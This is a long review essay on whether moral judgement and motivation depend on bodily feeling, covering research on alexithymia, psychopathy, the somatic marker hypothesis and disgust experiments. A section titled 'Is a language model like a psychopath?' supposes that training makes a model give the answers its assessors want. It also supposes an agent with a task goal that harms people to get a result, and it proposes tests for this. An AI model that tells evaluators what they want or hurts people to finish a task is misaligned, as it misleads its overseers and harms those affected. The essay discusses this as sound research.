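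However, the heartbeat-counting test is poor. Someone who knows that hearts beat about once a second can score well by counting seconds, and when researchers tell people to report only the beats they feel, accuracy drops by about half. *Disentangling interoceptive abilities in alexithymia* found that people with more alexithymia counted better, though they were worse at judging how well they had done. So these results don't rule out a link between alexithymia and interoception.

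Questionnaires about the body give stronger results, but the results depend on the questionnaire. In *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the relationship between subjective interoception*, which covered 32 studies, Van Bael, Scarfo and colleagues (2024) found that alexithymia correlated at 0.57 with confusion about bodily states such as hunger, but only at −0.05 with simple awareness of bodily sensations. People with alexithymia may therefore notice their bodies about as much as others do but find it harder to interpret what they notice. Part of the larger correlation may come from the method, since people who report confusion about their emotions on one questionnaire will probably report confusion about hunger on another.

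It is also unclear whether sensing their own bodies helps people care about others. *Heartfelt empathy?* found no significant correlation between interoceptive awareness and any part of a standard empathy questionnaire. In *Dissociating cognitive and affective empathy across psychopathy dimensions*, people who said they sensed their bodies accurately had more cognitive empathy but no more affective empathy. The motivation claim would lead us to expect a link with affective empathy, because that kind involves being moved.

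### Pushing a stranger off a bridge

Patil and Silani (2014), in *Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia*, asked 331 Italian speakers about two imaginary emergencies. In the first, they could push a large stranger off a footbridge to stop a trolley from killing five people. In the second, they could flip a switch to divert toxic fumes from a room with five patients into a room with one. Both acts kill one person and save five, but participants rated pushing the stranger as less morally appropriate than flipping the switch, with averages of 2.5 and 4.6 out of 7.

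Each extra point on the alexithymia scale raised the odds of a more favourable rating for pushing by about 2.5 per cent, so the odds for two people 20 points apart would differ by a factor of about 1.6. People with more alexithymia also reported less empathic concern, meaning warmth and compassion towards people in trouble, and Patil and Silani argue that this is why they objected less to pushing.

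This explanation accounts for very little of the result. A rise of one standard deviation in alexithymia was associated, through empathic concern, with a rise of only about 0.015 standard deviations in the rating for pushing. At 1.7 per cent per point, the link between alexithymia and the fumes case was not much weaker than the link with pushing, though it just missed statistical significance. So the study doesn't establish that alexithymia matters more when people must harm someone with their own hands.

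People with more alexithymia were more likely to say that they go to pieces when they see someone who badly needs help, so they were not simply unfeeling. Their distress was about their own discomfort, and such distress can lead a person to leave as easily as to help.

Philosophers call the choice to push "utilitarian", after the theory that the right act is the one with the best results for everyone. People who push may simply mind killing the stranger less, though the label suggests that they care more about the five. Suppose Anna's concern for the five gives her a reason of strength 10 to push, but her horror of killing the stranger gives her a reason of strength 15 not to, so she refuses. Bruno's concern has a strength of 6 and his horror a strength of 3, so he gives the utilitarian answer even though he cares less than Anna about both the five and the stranger.

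People can also reach Bruno's answer by thinking harder. Patil and Silani cite studies in which people with better working memory, or a habit of distrusting their first reaction, were more willing to sacrifice one person to save five. But Gleichgerrcht and Young (2013), in *Low Levels of Empathic Concern Predict Utilitarian Moral Judgment*, found that people who chose the sacrifice had less empathic concern than those who refused. We would expect the opposite if strong compassion for the five usually drove the choice.

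Researchers need more than one dilemma to tell Bruno from a devoted utilitarian. If pushing the stranger would save nobody, or only a broken trolley, the utilitarian will refuse, but someone with little aversion to harm may still not mind much. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes the CNI model, which uses dilemmas varied in this way to estimate separately how much people respond to consequences, how much they respond to moral rules, and how much they prefer to do nothing.

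### Reaching the same judgement without the feeling

Brewer and colleagues used a more everyday task with 25 autistic and 22 non-autistic adults, matched for alexithymia. Participants read 100 statements, such as "I broke your phone on purpose" and "I could easily hurt you", and rated how acceptable it would be to say each one to someone. They then read the statements again and picked the emotion each one made them feel.

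Among the non-autistic participants, alexithymia correlated at 0.72 with unusual moral ratings. Those with more alexithymia thought it more acceptable to say things that frighten, anger or sadden people. Participants who picked unusual emotions also gave unusual moral ratings, with a correlation of 0.74. We would expect this if they judged the statements by how the statements made them feel.

Among the autistic participants, the same two correlations were −0.05 and 0.09. Yet their average moral ratings were no different from the other group's. Brewer and colleagues suggest that they may have relied on learned social norms rather than their emotional reactions. The groups were small, so the exact correlations are uncertain, but the difference in correlations between the groups is too large to attribute easily to chance.

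If the explanation is right, people can reach ordinary moral judgements in at least two ways, and only one of them is impaired when a person can't identify his feelings. That is a problem for the view that moral judgement requires emotion. It is less of a problem for the motivation claim, because Brewer and colleagues asked what was acceptable to say and did not test how anyone treated other people. *Divergent roles of autistic and alexithymic traits in utilitarian moral judgments* reports that, among autistic adults facing sacrificial dilemmas, alexithymic traits go with more willingness to sacrifice someone and autistic traits go with less, perhaps because the thought of doing it is distressing.

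### Blair's brake on violence

Psychopathy overlaps only slightly with alexithymia. Burghart and Mier (2022), in *No feelings for me, no feelings for you*, combined 72 articles on 15,016 people. Their abstract gives a correlation of 0.21 between psychopathy and alexithymia. Psychopathy was also associated with less empathic concern (−0.29) and less readiness to take another person's perspective (−0.22). These correlations are modest, even though people associate psychopathy with having no empathy at all.

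In an influential account of what goes wrong in psychopathy, the psychologist James Blair suggested that people have an innate mechanism that interrupts an attack when the victim shows distress. Dogs seem to have a similar one, since the winner of a fight usually stops when the loser bares its throat. As evidence for the mechanism in people, *Cognitive-Emotional and Inhibitory Deficits as a Window to Moral Decision-Making Difficulties* (Zucchelli and Ugazio, 2019) cites observations that children aged four to seven generally stop being aggressive when the other child looks sad.

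When a boy hits his sister and sees her cry, her crying is unpleasant for him. After this happens several times, the thought of hitting her becomes unpleasant too, much as the thought of touching a stove does for a child who has burned herself on one. In Blair's account, a boy whose mechanism is weak never acquires this aversion. He still learns that hitting is against the rules, but he sees this as no different from any other rule adults have made.

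Children as young as three will say that talking in class is fine if the teacher allows it, but that pulling someone's hair is wrong even if the teacher allows it. Psychologists call rules like the one against talking conventional, and rules like the one against hair-pulling moral. If Blair is right, people with psychopathy should have trouble telling the two kinds apart.

In 1995 Blair tested patients in secure psychiatric hospitals on moral rules, such as not hitting, and conventional ones, such as not talking in class. *Psychopaths and blame* explains that those with psychopathy treated talking in class like hitting, rather than the reverse, and tended to say that every breach was wrong whatever anyone in authority said. Blair thought they couldn't tell the two kinds of rule apart. But a patient who can tell them apart may still condemn every breach because he hopes for release and thinks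 it safer to seem reformed.

### What psychopathic offenders know

Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl separated these explanations in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?* (2012). They gave 109 prisoners a forced choice between moral and conventional wrongs, so the prisoners could no longer play it safe by condemning everything. Prisoners with higher total psychopathy scores did no worse than those with lower scores. Blair's finding therefore probably reflected how his patients chose to answer more than what they knew.

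Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser (2010) found a similar result with sacrificial dilemmas. Psychopathic offenders, other offenders and healthy people all showed much the same pattern of judgements. Cima and colleagues concluded that people with psychopathy know right from wrong but lack the motivation to act on it.

Other experiments did find differences, so Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2016), in *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?*, combined 23 studies with 4,376 participants. Psychopathy correlated at 0.16 with unusual choices in sacrificial dilemmas and at 0.10 with less developed moral reasoning, measured by asking people which reasons matter most in a hard case. It therefore accounted for less than 3 per cent of the variation in choices and about 1 per cent in reasoning.

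Even the larger of these figures may overstate any lack of understanding. Marshall and colleagues counted willingness to sacrifice one person as the unusual answer, though many philosophers think it is the correct one. A prisoner who would push the stranger may understand the rule against killing as well as anyone but find it easier to break.

The wording of the question also matters. *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* distinguishes asking whether it is appropriate to sacrifice someone from asking "Would you do it?" People with more psychopathic traits answered the first question much as others did, but were more likely to say yes to the second. This fits the view that people can know what is right without being motivated to do it, although saying that one would sacrifice someone does not show that one actually would.

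*Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* examined the two kinds of harm separately, whereas most moral dilemmas combine them. People from the general public with strong psychopathic traits judged causing physical harm as others did, but judged causing fear differently. Zucchelli and Ugazio link this to signs that people with psychopathy have weaker bodily reactions to threats. People with these traits may know from social rules that injuring someone is wrong, but have less experience of fear to help them judge how bad it is to be threatened.

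Danziger's patients similarly underestimated the pain caused by the accidents in the video clips. In both cases, lacking a feeling seems to impair one part of a person's moral knowledge and leave the rest intact.

Young, Koenigs and colleagues (2012) found that psychopathic offenders were more forgiving than other offenders of people who had harmed someone by accident. Brewer and colleagues mention a similar finding for alexithymia. A missing emotional reaction to the harm may explain both findings. Most people recognize that an accident was unintended, but they still feel that something bad was done to the victim, and this feeling makes them judge it more harshly. Someone without that reaction judges only by the innocent intention. His judgement is unusual, but it isn't obviously worse.

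### Fear or attention?

Even if people with psychopathy know the rules, they might still behave badly because they learn too little from punishment. In 1957 the psychologist David Lykken had prisoners and students learn a maze by pressing levers. At each step, one lever moved them forward and some of the wrong levers gave them a shock. Nobody told them to avoid the shocks. The psychopathic prisoners learned the maze about as well as the others, but they were worse at learning to avoid the levers that gave shocks. Lykken thought they didn't fear the shocks enough beforehand to change what they did.

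Later work complicated this explanation. In 1970 Frank Schmauk found that psychopathic prisoners were good at avoiding mistakes that cost them money. So they could learn from punishment, at least when they cared about the loss.

Joseph Newman, who worked with Young on the study of accidents, offered a rival explanation. He argued that people with psychopathy have trouble noticing anything outside what they are focusing on. In one of his experiments, prisoners played a card game that paid well at first and then got worse and worse. The psychopathic prisoners kept playing long after they should have stopped. When the experimenters made them wait five seconds after each card and look at the result, they stopped sooner and kept more of their winnings.

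Newman's group later tested fear itself. They showed prisoners letters in two colours, one of which sometimes came before a shock, and measured how strongly the prisoners startled at a sudden noise. When the task was to name the colour, which made them attend to the threat, psychopathic prisoners startled as much as the others. They startled less only when the task made them attend to something else about the letters.

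This is hard to explain if they can't feel fear. But attention may not be the whole explanation, because a threat normally grabs people's attention by frightening them. If a threat frightens someone less, he will more easily overlook it while busy, so a weak fear response could itself cause the lapse in attention.

Something similar may happen with empathy. Meffert and colleagues (2013) scanned the brains of 18 psychopathic offenders and 26 other men while the men watched films of one hand stroking, hitting or pushing away another. Zucchelli and Ugazio report that the offenders had weaker responses in the brain regions that people use when they experience such things themselves. When Meffert and colleagues then asked all the men to try to feel what the people in the films were feeling, the offenders' responses rose and most of the difference between the groups disappeared.

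The offenders therefore seem able to respond to others' pain but less inclined to do so unprompted. Activity in these regions is weak evidence of feeling, since it also appears in people who can't feel pain, and an offender may respond when asked to in a scanner without becoming kinder outside it. A con man, for example, needs some ability to imagine what his victim feels, and he can use it when it helps him.

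### "They know, but they don't care"

Cima and colleagues are roughly right about moral knowledge. Most people with psychopathy can tell right from wrong in ordinary cases, and Marshall and colleagues' analysis would have detected large deficits. But their knowledge has gaps, particularly about fear, and most tests can't distinguish a person's own judgement from his report of what others think. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes an experiment in which some people judged whether an act was acceptable to them and others judged whether society would accept it. The results suggest that people with more psychopathic traits make both judgements somewhat differently from people with fewer.

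Caring comes in degrees, so "don't care" is also too simple. Psychopathy is an extreme of traits that everyone has to some extent, and a man with a high score may still be fond of his daughter. These traits also need not occur together. *Rational, emotional, or both?* found that the four parts of the standard checklist (interpersonal, emotional, lifestyle and antisocial) had contrasting links with moral decisions, which a total score can hide.

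Most of the evidence is from men in prison, where psychopathy comes with many other things that could affect moral behaviour. Zucchelli and Ugazio review evidence that exposure to violence in childhood can both dull empathy and make psychopathic traits more likely. Suppose a man who was beaten as a child now robs people. His weak response to his victims' fear might be a cause of the robberies, but the beatings that weakened it may also have led him to crime in other ways.

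Studies outside prison avoid some of these problems. In *Reliability and Construct Validity of the Psychopathic Personality Inventory-Revised*, a study of Swedes without criminal records, people who scored high on coldheartedness found others' pain less unpleasant to watch, and they sweated and frowned less while watching it. So weaker bodily responses to suffering go with coldness in ordinary people. The study doesn't show that the bodily response produces the concern, since someone who cares less about another person will react less when that person is hurt.

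### Is a language model like a psychopath?

The comparison between psychopathic offenders and language models holds well in one respect, since both can explain why cruelty is wrong without the bodily reaction most people have to it. Blair's patients also had reason to give the answers their assessors wanted, and training gives a model a similar reason, or at least a similar tendency.

But people with psychopathy still get hungry, feel pain and enjoy food, sex and excitement, and researchers have linked the condition to a heightened sensitivity to reward. This is evidence that having a body isn't enough to make someone care about others. It is much weaker evidence about whether a body is necessary, because people with psychopathy lack something narrower than a body, such as a strong, spontaneous response to fear and distress.

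Psychopaths' appetites also explain much of the harm they do. A con man wants his victim's money, and too little holds him back. A model has no use for the money, and if it had no goals, its lack of compassion would be harmless. The comparison is more worrying when training or a user gives the model a goal. An agent that has to finish a task and has no aversion to hurting people is like the con man in that too little stops it from harming them to get a result, even though it wants nothing for itself. Whether a model acts on its stated moral judgements in that situation is a separate question from whether it has a body.

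Models and psychopathic offenders also learn differently. Lykken's prisoners could get a shock and keep pressing the same lever. When developers penalise a reply, training changes the network directly, whether or not anything in it resembles fear or attention. Developers more often struggle to make what the model learned carry over to situations that the training didn't include.

People can judge by learned norms without being psychopathic. The autistic participants in Brewer and colleagues' study seem to have judged this way, and their moral ratings were ordinary. This shows that relying less on one's emotional reactions is different from being callous. It doesn't show that norms would be enough for a machine, because the participants had feelings and attachments of their own.

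Researchers could test the comparison by giving models Brewer and colleagues' statements and checking whether the models, like people with psychopathic traits, misjudge threats more than physical harm. They may well not, because text describes fear at great length. In a second test, based on Meffert's instruction, researchers could give a model a task in which the quickest method hurts someone, and in half the runs ask it to consider first how that person would feel. If the reminder made the model choose a kinder method, the model would have had the relevant knowledge but failed to use it unprompted, as models did when they listed few feelings for words such as "justice". If the model hurt the person despite the reminder, the comparison with the con man would be much harder to dismiss.

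## Do good decisions depend on signals from the body?

Many people with psychopathy can explain what is right without being moved to do it, and most have been like that since they were young. Brain damage can produce a similar gap in an adult. One such patient, known as EVR or Elliot, lost tissue on both sides of his brain because of a tumour. The damage centred on the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the part of the frontal lobes above the eye sockets. According to *The somatic marker hypothesis* (Dunn, Dalgleish and Lawrence, 2006), a critical review, he still scored normally or better on tests of memory, attention and reasoning, and he still knew how people ought to behave. But he could no longer plan ahead, and he tended to choose unsuitable friends and business partners.

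Antonio Damasio, who studied EVR, noticed that this patient and others like him also had trouble feeling and expressing emotion. He suspected that this was why they chose badly. His explanation, the somatic marker hypothesis, is probably the best-known scientific support for the motivation claim. It implies that someone can know all the relevant facts and still choose badly because they lack a bodily signal.

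### From an old loss to a gut feeling

Suppose a woman lent money to a charming colleague, and her stomach sank when she realised she would never get it back. *The somatic marker hypothesis and the possible functions of the prefrontal cortex* (Damasio, 1996) proposes that her ventromedial prefrontal cortex stores a link between that kind of situation and that bodily reaction. It doesn't need to store the reaction itself, because her brain can produce it again.

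Years later, another charming man asks her to invest in his restaurant. She recalls what she knows about such ventures and imagines how this one might turn out. At nearly the same time, the stored link activates regions such as the amygdala, which set off the body's emotional reactions. Her stomach tightens, and the parts of her brain that map her body register the change. Because this happens while she is imagining the investment, it marks that option as bad. She may notice this reaction, called a somatic marker, as a gut feeling, or it may bias her choice without her noticing.

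Damasio thinks somatic markers support reasoning rather than replace it, by letting a person quickly drop some options and think only about the rest. Without the markers, they would have to compare every option and every possible outcome by logic alone, which is slow and unreliable when nobody can calculate the outcomes.

Her stomach doesn't have to tighten, either. Damasio calls the route through the body the "body loop". In the "as-if body loop", her brain bypasses the body and sets its map of the body directly to the pattern a tight stomach would have produced. He thinks the body loop came first, both in evolution and in each person's life, but that the as-if loop has since replaced it in many cases.

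### Four decks of cards

EVR's trouble was obvious in his life but not in standard tests, so Damasio's group at the University of Iowa devised one that would reveal it. In the Iowa Gambling Task, a player gets a loan of $2,000 in play money and picks 100 cards, one at a time, from four decks. Every card wins something, but some also carry a loss. Nobody tells the player how the decks differ. The first ten cards of each deck work out as follows, with the individual losses for deck A coming from *Is deck C an advantageous deck in the Iowa Gambling Task?*:

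| Deck | Win per card | Losses in ten cards | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | five, of $150 to $350 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | one, of $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | five, averaging $50 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | one, of $250 | +$250 |

Healthy players try all the decks and gradually move to C and D. In the first experiment, 44 healthy people did this, but six patients with ventromedial damage kept preferring A and B until they had lost their loan and had to borrow more.

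The Iowa group then measured skin conductance, which rises when a person sweats slightly from arousal. After some losses, healthy players began to sweat more in the seconds before they took a card from a bad deck. The patients sweated when they lost money, but not before they took a card.

In a further experiment, Bechara and colleagues stopped the game every ten cards to ask players what they knew about it (*Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy*, 1997). They concluded that healthy players were already sweating ahead of risky choices, and had begun to choose well, before they could say which decks were risky. Three of the six patients eventually worked out which decks were bad but kept choosing from them. This is the most striking result for the debate about values, because the patients' knowledge didn't guide their choices.

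### What the players knew

Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, suspected that healthy players knew more than the Iowa group's broad questions had revealed. They had 20 students play the game and, from the twentieth card on, asked them to rate each deck, estimate its average payout, and name the deck they would choose if they could use only one.

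At every check, most students favoured one of the two decks that had paid them best so far. Students who chose well nearly always gave answers that would have justified the choice. The students identified a good deck more reliably than they picked from one, perhaps because they were still exploring. Another 20 students who answered the original questions played about equally well, so the detailed questions probably hadn't taught anyone the strategy.

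Maia and McClelland acknowledge that their results don't show that conscious knowledge produced the choices, and they didn't measure skin conductance. But if players already know which decks are good, we don't need to assume an unconscious bodily warning to explain their choices. The sweating could come from the knowledge, as when someone sweats because she knows she is about to take a risk.

The Iowa group replied in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis* (Bechara, Damasio and colleagues, 2005). Their main point, as Dunn and colleagues report it, was that the theory needs emotional signals to assist thinking but doesn't need them to be unconscious. They added that people often know the better option and take the worse one, so something besides knowledge must affect their choices. Dunn and colleagues see this as a retreat that makes the theory hard to tell apart from its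 rivals. I think the reply is fair as far as values are concerned, because whether a gut feeling changes what a person does matters more than whether she is aware of it.

### Does the sweating steer the choice?

The bad decks have bigger wins and losses than the good ones, so players might sweat because the stakes are high. Tomb and colleagues tested this in 2002 by giving the good decks the bigger wins and losses. Players then sweated more before picking from the good decks, but still picked from them. The Damasio group answered that a marker can be positive as well as negative. But then a player can't tell from sweating alone whether to pick from a deck, and Maia and McClelland point out that the group had not found another bodily signal that distinguishes positive markers from negative ones.

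The effect is also small. *Sweating the small stuff* (Simonovic, Stupple and colleagues, 2019) combined studies of healthy players and found a correlation of 0.22 between sweating before choices and playing well. The difference in sweating between good and bad decks was smaller, at 0.10. Both figures may be too high, because studies that found nothing were probably less likely to be published.

Most of these studies compared people who sweat a lot with people who sweat little, but Damasio's theory is about whether a reaction before a particular choice changes that choice. In *Unlocking new insights into the somatic marker hypothesis with multilevel logistic models*, Duplessis-Marcotte, Caron and Marin (2025) reanalysed data from 49 players to separate the two. When a player sweated one standard deviation more than was usual for her, the odds that she would take her next card from a risky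 deck rose by 14 per cent, whereas a successful warning should have lowered them. The effect appeared mainly in the first 30 cards. Duplessis-Marcotte and colleagues suggest that the signal may start to steer people towards safer decks later in the game, but their data don't establish this.

A simpler game gave no better support for the somatic marker hypothesis. In *Testing the somatic marker hypothesis in decisions-from-experience with non-stationary outcome probabilities*, Wright and Rakow (2023) had people choose between two "money machines" whose odds changed without warning. In two experiments with 36 people each, players learned which machine was better, but sweating before a choice did not reliably predict whether they chose well.

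The patients' poor play has another possible explanation. Deck B pays $100 a card for some time before its first $1,250 loss, so players have to give up a habit that has been working. When Fellows and Farah shuffled the cards to remove this early advantage, patients with ventromedial damage played about as well as healthy people. The patients may therefore have trouble changing course when an option turns bad. That could still involve emotion, since a painful loss is a good reason to stop, but it doesn't have to. Wright and Rakow also cite a study of people with schizophrenia that complicates this explanation. Those with the most severe negative symptoms learned the original game normally but did badly when the good decks later changed, so people who are poor at changing course can apparently still play the original game well.

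### People with less feedback from the body

If bodily signals guide choices, people who receive fewer of them should choose worse. This is a more direct test than measuring sweat.

North and O'Carroll (2001), in *Decision making in patients with spinal cord damage*, gave the gambling task to people with complete tetraplegia from an injury at the sixth vertebra of the neck, which cuts off most of the feedback that travels up the spinal cord. The patients chose much the same decks as healthy people and ended up with similar amounts of money. However, their brains could still receive signals from the body through hormones in the blood and through the vagus nerve, which connects the brain to the heart and gut and bypasses the spinal cord.

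Pure autonomic failure is harder for the theory to explain. In this illness, which usually begins in middle age, people lose the nerves that produce automatic reactions such as sweating and a racing heart, so the brain has little reaction to sense. Heims and colleagues (2004), in *Social and motivational functioning is not critically dependent on feedback*, found that such patients were unimpaired at the gambling task, at recognising facial expressions and at working out what other people think. Dunn and colleagues report that the six patients chose the good decks more often than the comparison group, so the small sample can't explain why no deficit appeared.

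The patients did worse on one test, which involved attributing emotions. Heims and colleagues think this test may depend more on a person's own feelings, but they say the result needs confirmation. If confirmed, it would suggest that bodily feedback helps people understand emotions, even if they can make good decisions without it.

One group of patients did fit the prediction. The Iowa group reported that 20 people with peripheral neuropathy, which reduces feedback from the body, were mildly impaired at the task. But when Dunn and colleagues wrote their review, these results had appeared only in conference abstracts, so readers could not check the methods.

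### What the as-if loop does to the theory

Damasio can explain the good results by saying that the patients used the as-if loop. They had lived with normal bodily reactions for decades, and their brains may have kept simulating those reactions after the real ones stopped. This explanation fits his statement in 1996, before these results, that changes in the body should have relatively little effect on most adult decisions.

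The theory is very hard to refute because it allows signals to influence decisions by several routes. If patients with reduced bodily feedback choose badly, that supports the body loop, and if they choose well, a defender of the theory can say they used the as-if loop or a bodily route that still works. Dunn and colleagues conclude that it is virtually impossible to find a person in whom every route is blocked.

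The theory would be easier to test if it specified in advance when people use each loop. Bechara suggested in 2004 that people rely on the body loop when outcomes are uncertain and on the as-if loop when outcomes are predictable. Outcomes in the gambling task are very uncertain at first, so on this version the patients with autonomic failure should have struggled, at least early on. They didn't, which is evidence against this version, though not conclusive, since feedback from their muscles was intact. Long-standing autonomic failure also seems to shrink parts of the insula and cingulate cortex, which help to represent the body's state. If so, the as-if loop may be partly damaged in these patients too, which would make their good play even harder to explain.

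The as-if loop also weakens the case for needing a body. If the loop is enough, an adult can choose well using a signal that arises entirely in the brain. It is then hard to say how a somatic marker differs from the learned values in ordinary reinforcement learning, which also mark an option as good or bad before anyone chooses it. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* argues similarly that, in Damasio's account, the body reacts after the brain has evaluated the event, so it is unclear why the brain would send that evaluation through the body before using it.

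Damasio's best answer is that the brain can simulate a bodily signal only after learning it from real ones. In 1996, when another scientist asked how much the body itself contributes, he said that bodily states are actively engaged during development and in unusual situations. Tests on people who lost bodily feedback as adults can't settle whether he is right about childhood.

### Who can feel their own heartbeat?

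Few people have lost feedback from their bodies, so researchers also compare healthy people who sense their bodies well with those who sense them badly. In 2010 Dunn and others measured this ability with heartbeat counting, because skin conductance shows only how a person's body reacts, not whether she senses the reaction. They found that bodily reactions influenced choices more in people who counted accurately. This helped them when their reactions favoured the better option and harmed them when their reactions favoured the worse one.

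If that is right, listening to one's body is only as useful as what the body has learned. But the finding depends on heartbeat counting, the same disputed test that researchers have used to study alexithymia. The usual score for each counting period is:

accuracy = 1 − |actual beats − reported beats| ÷ actual beats

Suppose two people feel none of their heartbeats, and both guess 60 beats for one minute. If one person's heart beat 60 times and the other's beat 80 times, the first gets a perfect score of 1 and the second gets 0.75, only because their heart rates differ.

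Newer tests try to separate sensing from guessing. In the heart rate discrimination task, which Nicolas Legrand and colleagues introduced in 2022, people judge whether a series of tones is faster or slower than their heartbeat. Over many trials, researchers can distinguish a habit of guessing too low from an inability to tell similar rates apart, but knowing one's usual heart rate still helps. The phase adjustment task removes that advantage by playing tones at the person's current heart rate. She turns a dial until the tones seem to fall in step with her heartbeats. The timings she chooses should be similar across trials if she feels her heartbeat, and will vary if she is guessing.

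Other researchers change the body's signals. They make it slightly harder to breathe through a mouthpiece and record when the person notices, or they give a drug that briefly speeds up the heart. A person who senses her heart well may sense her breathing poorly, so a result from one organ doesn't show how well she senses her body in general.

### Damage before and after people learn right from wrong

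Patients with ventromedial damage also differ from other people in their moral judgements. In 2007 Michael Koenigs and colleagues, including Damasio, gave moral dilemmas to six people who had suffered such damage as adults. The patients were more willing than others to approve of directly harming one person to save several, for example by smothering a crying baby so that soldiers don't find a group of villagers in hiding. They judged dilemmas without direct personal harm much as other people did, and they also rejected killings that would benefit only the killer.

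These patients' answers changed only where a strong aversion to the act conflicted with a good outcome, so they had not lost their moral knowledge. We would expect a weaker emotional reaction to matter in those cases. As with people with alexithymia, they may approve of the sacrifice only because they mind the killing less.

Damage in early childhood seems to have a more serious effect. Anderson, Bechara and colleagues (1999), in *Impairment of social and moral behavior related to early damage*, studied two adults who had suffered prefrontal damage before they were 16 months old. Both had normal basic mental abilities and had grown up in stable families, but they lied, stole, showed little remorse and were insensitive to the future consequences of their actions. In these respects they were similar to people damaged as adults, or worse. Unlike patients such as EVR, they also could not reason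 normally about social and moral problems. Anderson and colleagues concluded that the damage had prevented them from learning moral rules properly.

Two patients are too few to support much, but a larger comparison found a similar pattern. In 2014 Bradley Taber-Thomas and colleagues asked people whether they would break a moral rule or hurt someone for their own benefit. People whose ventromedial damage dated from childhood said yes more often than healthy people, while those whose damage occurred in adulthood said yes about as often as healthy people.

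This suggests that people need the ventromedial prefrontal cortex more to acquire moral values than to keep judging by them. However, a person can keep the judgement without keeping the value. EVR could still say what a sensible or decent person would do, but his own choices no longer reflected that judgement.

It is less clear that these children lacked bodily feeling. As far as anyone knows, their bodies still reacted to a burn or a scolding. They may have been unable to connect such reactions with the situations that led to them, as Damasio's theory implies, or had trouble learning from bad results of any kind. By comparison, people born unable to feel pain lack one of the strongest bodily signals, yet many come to care about others.

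Researchers could help answer this question by studying moral development in people with familial dysautonomia, an inherited condition in which many of the nerves that sense and regulate the body never develop properly. If these people learn to judge and treat others normally, moral learning probably doesn't depend on full bodily feedback, even in childhood. Damasio's claim about development would look much stronger if they had the same moral difficulties as people with early prefrontal damage.

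## Do passing bodily states change moral judgements?

In Damasio's theory, the body reacts to the thing a person is deciding about. An investor's stomach tightens, for example, because a restaurant looks like a bad investment. In the 2000s psychologists began to test whether bodily states unrelated to an act, which they call incidental, can also change how wrong the act seems. For example, a woman reading about a shoplifter might condemn him more harshly if the room smells of rotting rubbish. Over the next decade, psychologists reported moral or social effects of bad smells, clean hands, warm cups, posture and missed meals.

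Many of the best-known of these results have failed in direct replications, which repeat an experiment with the original method, usually on more people. The results had seemed to be very direct evidence that moral judgement depends on bodily feeling, because the experimenter changes the person's bodily state and leaves the facts of the case the same.

### A flash of disgust

Wheatley and Haidt (2005), in *Hypnotic Disgust Makes Moral Judgments More Severe*, hypnotised 64 people and told them to feel "a brief pang of disgust" whenever they read a certain word, then to forget the instruction. The word was "take" for half of them and "often" for the others. Afterwards they read six stories about people such as a bribe-taking congressman and a shoplifter, and rated how wrong each act was from 0 to 100. Ratings averaged 73.9 for the three stories that contained their word and 64.7 for the other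 three.

A second experiment with 94 new people found a smaller difference, 73.4 against 69.6, which was statistically significant on one test but not on another. It also included a story in which nobody does anything wrong: Dan, a student representative, picks discussion topics that will interest both professors and students. People rated this at 2.7 without their word and 14.0 with it. One explained, "It just seems like he's up to something," though 14.0 is still near the bottom of the scale.

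Both analyses excluded about a third of the participants, mostly because those participants remembered the instruction. Excluding them was reasonable, since someone who knows why she feels sick may ignore the feeling or play along, but it left only 45 people in one analysis and 63 in the other.

*Disgust as embodied moral judgment* (Schnall, Haidt and colleagues, 2008) reports four experiments, each with between about 40 and 130 people. Participants made moral judgements near a foul smell, at a filthy desk, after recalling something disgusting, or after watching an addict search a filthy toilet in the film *Trainspotting*. Disgust made judgements harsher in the first experiment, but in the other three it did so only among people who said they paid close attention to their bodily sensations.

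In a pilot study, people plunged an arm into something slimy, and their moral judgements did not change. Schnall and her colleagues suggested that people discounted their disgust because it so obviously came from the slime. That may be true, but it makes the theory hard to test, because a failure to find an effect can be explained by saying that the source of disgust was either too weak or too obvious.

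### Fifty experiments together

*Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?* (Landy and Goodwin, 2015) combined 50 experiments, 19 of them unpublished. On average, disgust made moral judgements harsher by 0.11 standard deviations, which would explain about 0.3 per cent of the variation in people's judgements. The average effect was 0.17 in the published experiments and 0.03 in the unpublished ones.

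The gap between published and unpublished results matters because the experiments were small, averaging about 100 people each. If the true effect is 0.11, an experiment with two groups of 50 would find a statistically significant effect less than one time in ten, and only when chance inflated the measured effect to at least about 0.4. If journals prefer significant results, the experiments they publish will exaggerate the effect.

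Landy and Goodwin used a standard method to correct for publication bias. Without that bias, the results of small experiments should scatter evenly on both sides of the average, but the published ones clustered on the high side. When they added estimated results for the ten experiments that seemed to be missing, the average fell to −0.01. Those ten results are guesses, so this doesn't prove that the effect is zero.

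Even the estimate of 0.11 may be too high, because many of the methods used to disgust people could also make them disapprove of someone. A student at a greasy desk may be annoyed with the experimenter who put her there, and someone watching *Trainspotting* may disapprove of the addict. Either reaction could carry over into the person's next moral judgement even if disgust had no effect.

Weak disgust doesn't easily explain the failures, because nearly all the experiments, including the unsuccessful ones, checked that people felt disgusted. In one that Landy and Goodwin describe, researchers used repeated pairings instead of hypnosis to make people feel disgust at the word "part". People judged the actions in stories containing the word to be no more wrong than those in the other stories.

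Schnall and her co-authors replied in *Landy and Goodwin confirmed most of our findings then drew the wrong conclusions*. The website of Schnall's laboratory at the University of Cambridge, *Emotions and Morality*, also says that other researchers replicated and extended the original finding. Several did, but counting successes is misleading if failures tend to go unpublished. Schnall and her co-authors made a better argument when they said that the kind of disgust matters. In Landy and Goodwin's analysis, tastes and smells had a clearer effect than pictures, and imagined disgust had almost none.

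### The bitter drink

The largest effect of a taste or smell on moral judgement came from a 2011 experiment by Kendall Eskine, Natalie Kacinik and Jesse Prinz, the philosopher who ties such judgements to bodily emotion. They gave 57 people a bitter herbal drink, fruit punch or water, then had them judge the six stories from Wheatley and Haidt's first experiment. The bitter-drink group judged more harshly than the water group by 1.09 standard deviations and more harshly than the punch group by 1.22, both unusually large effects for psychology.

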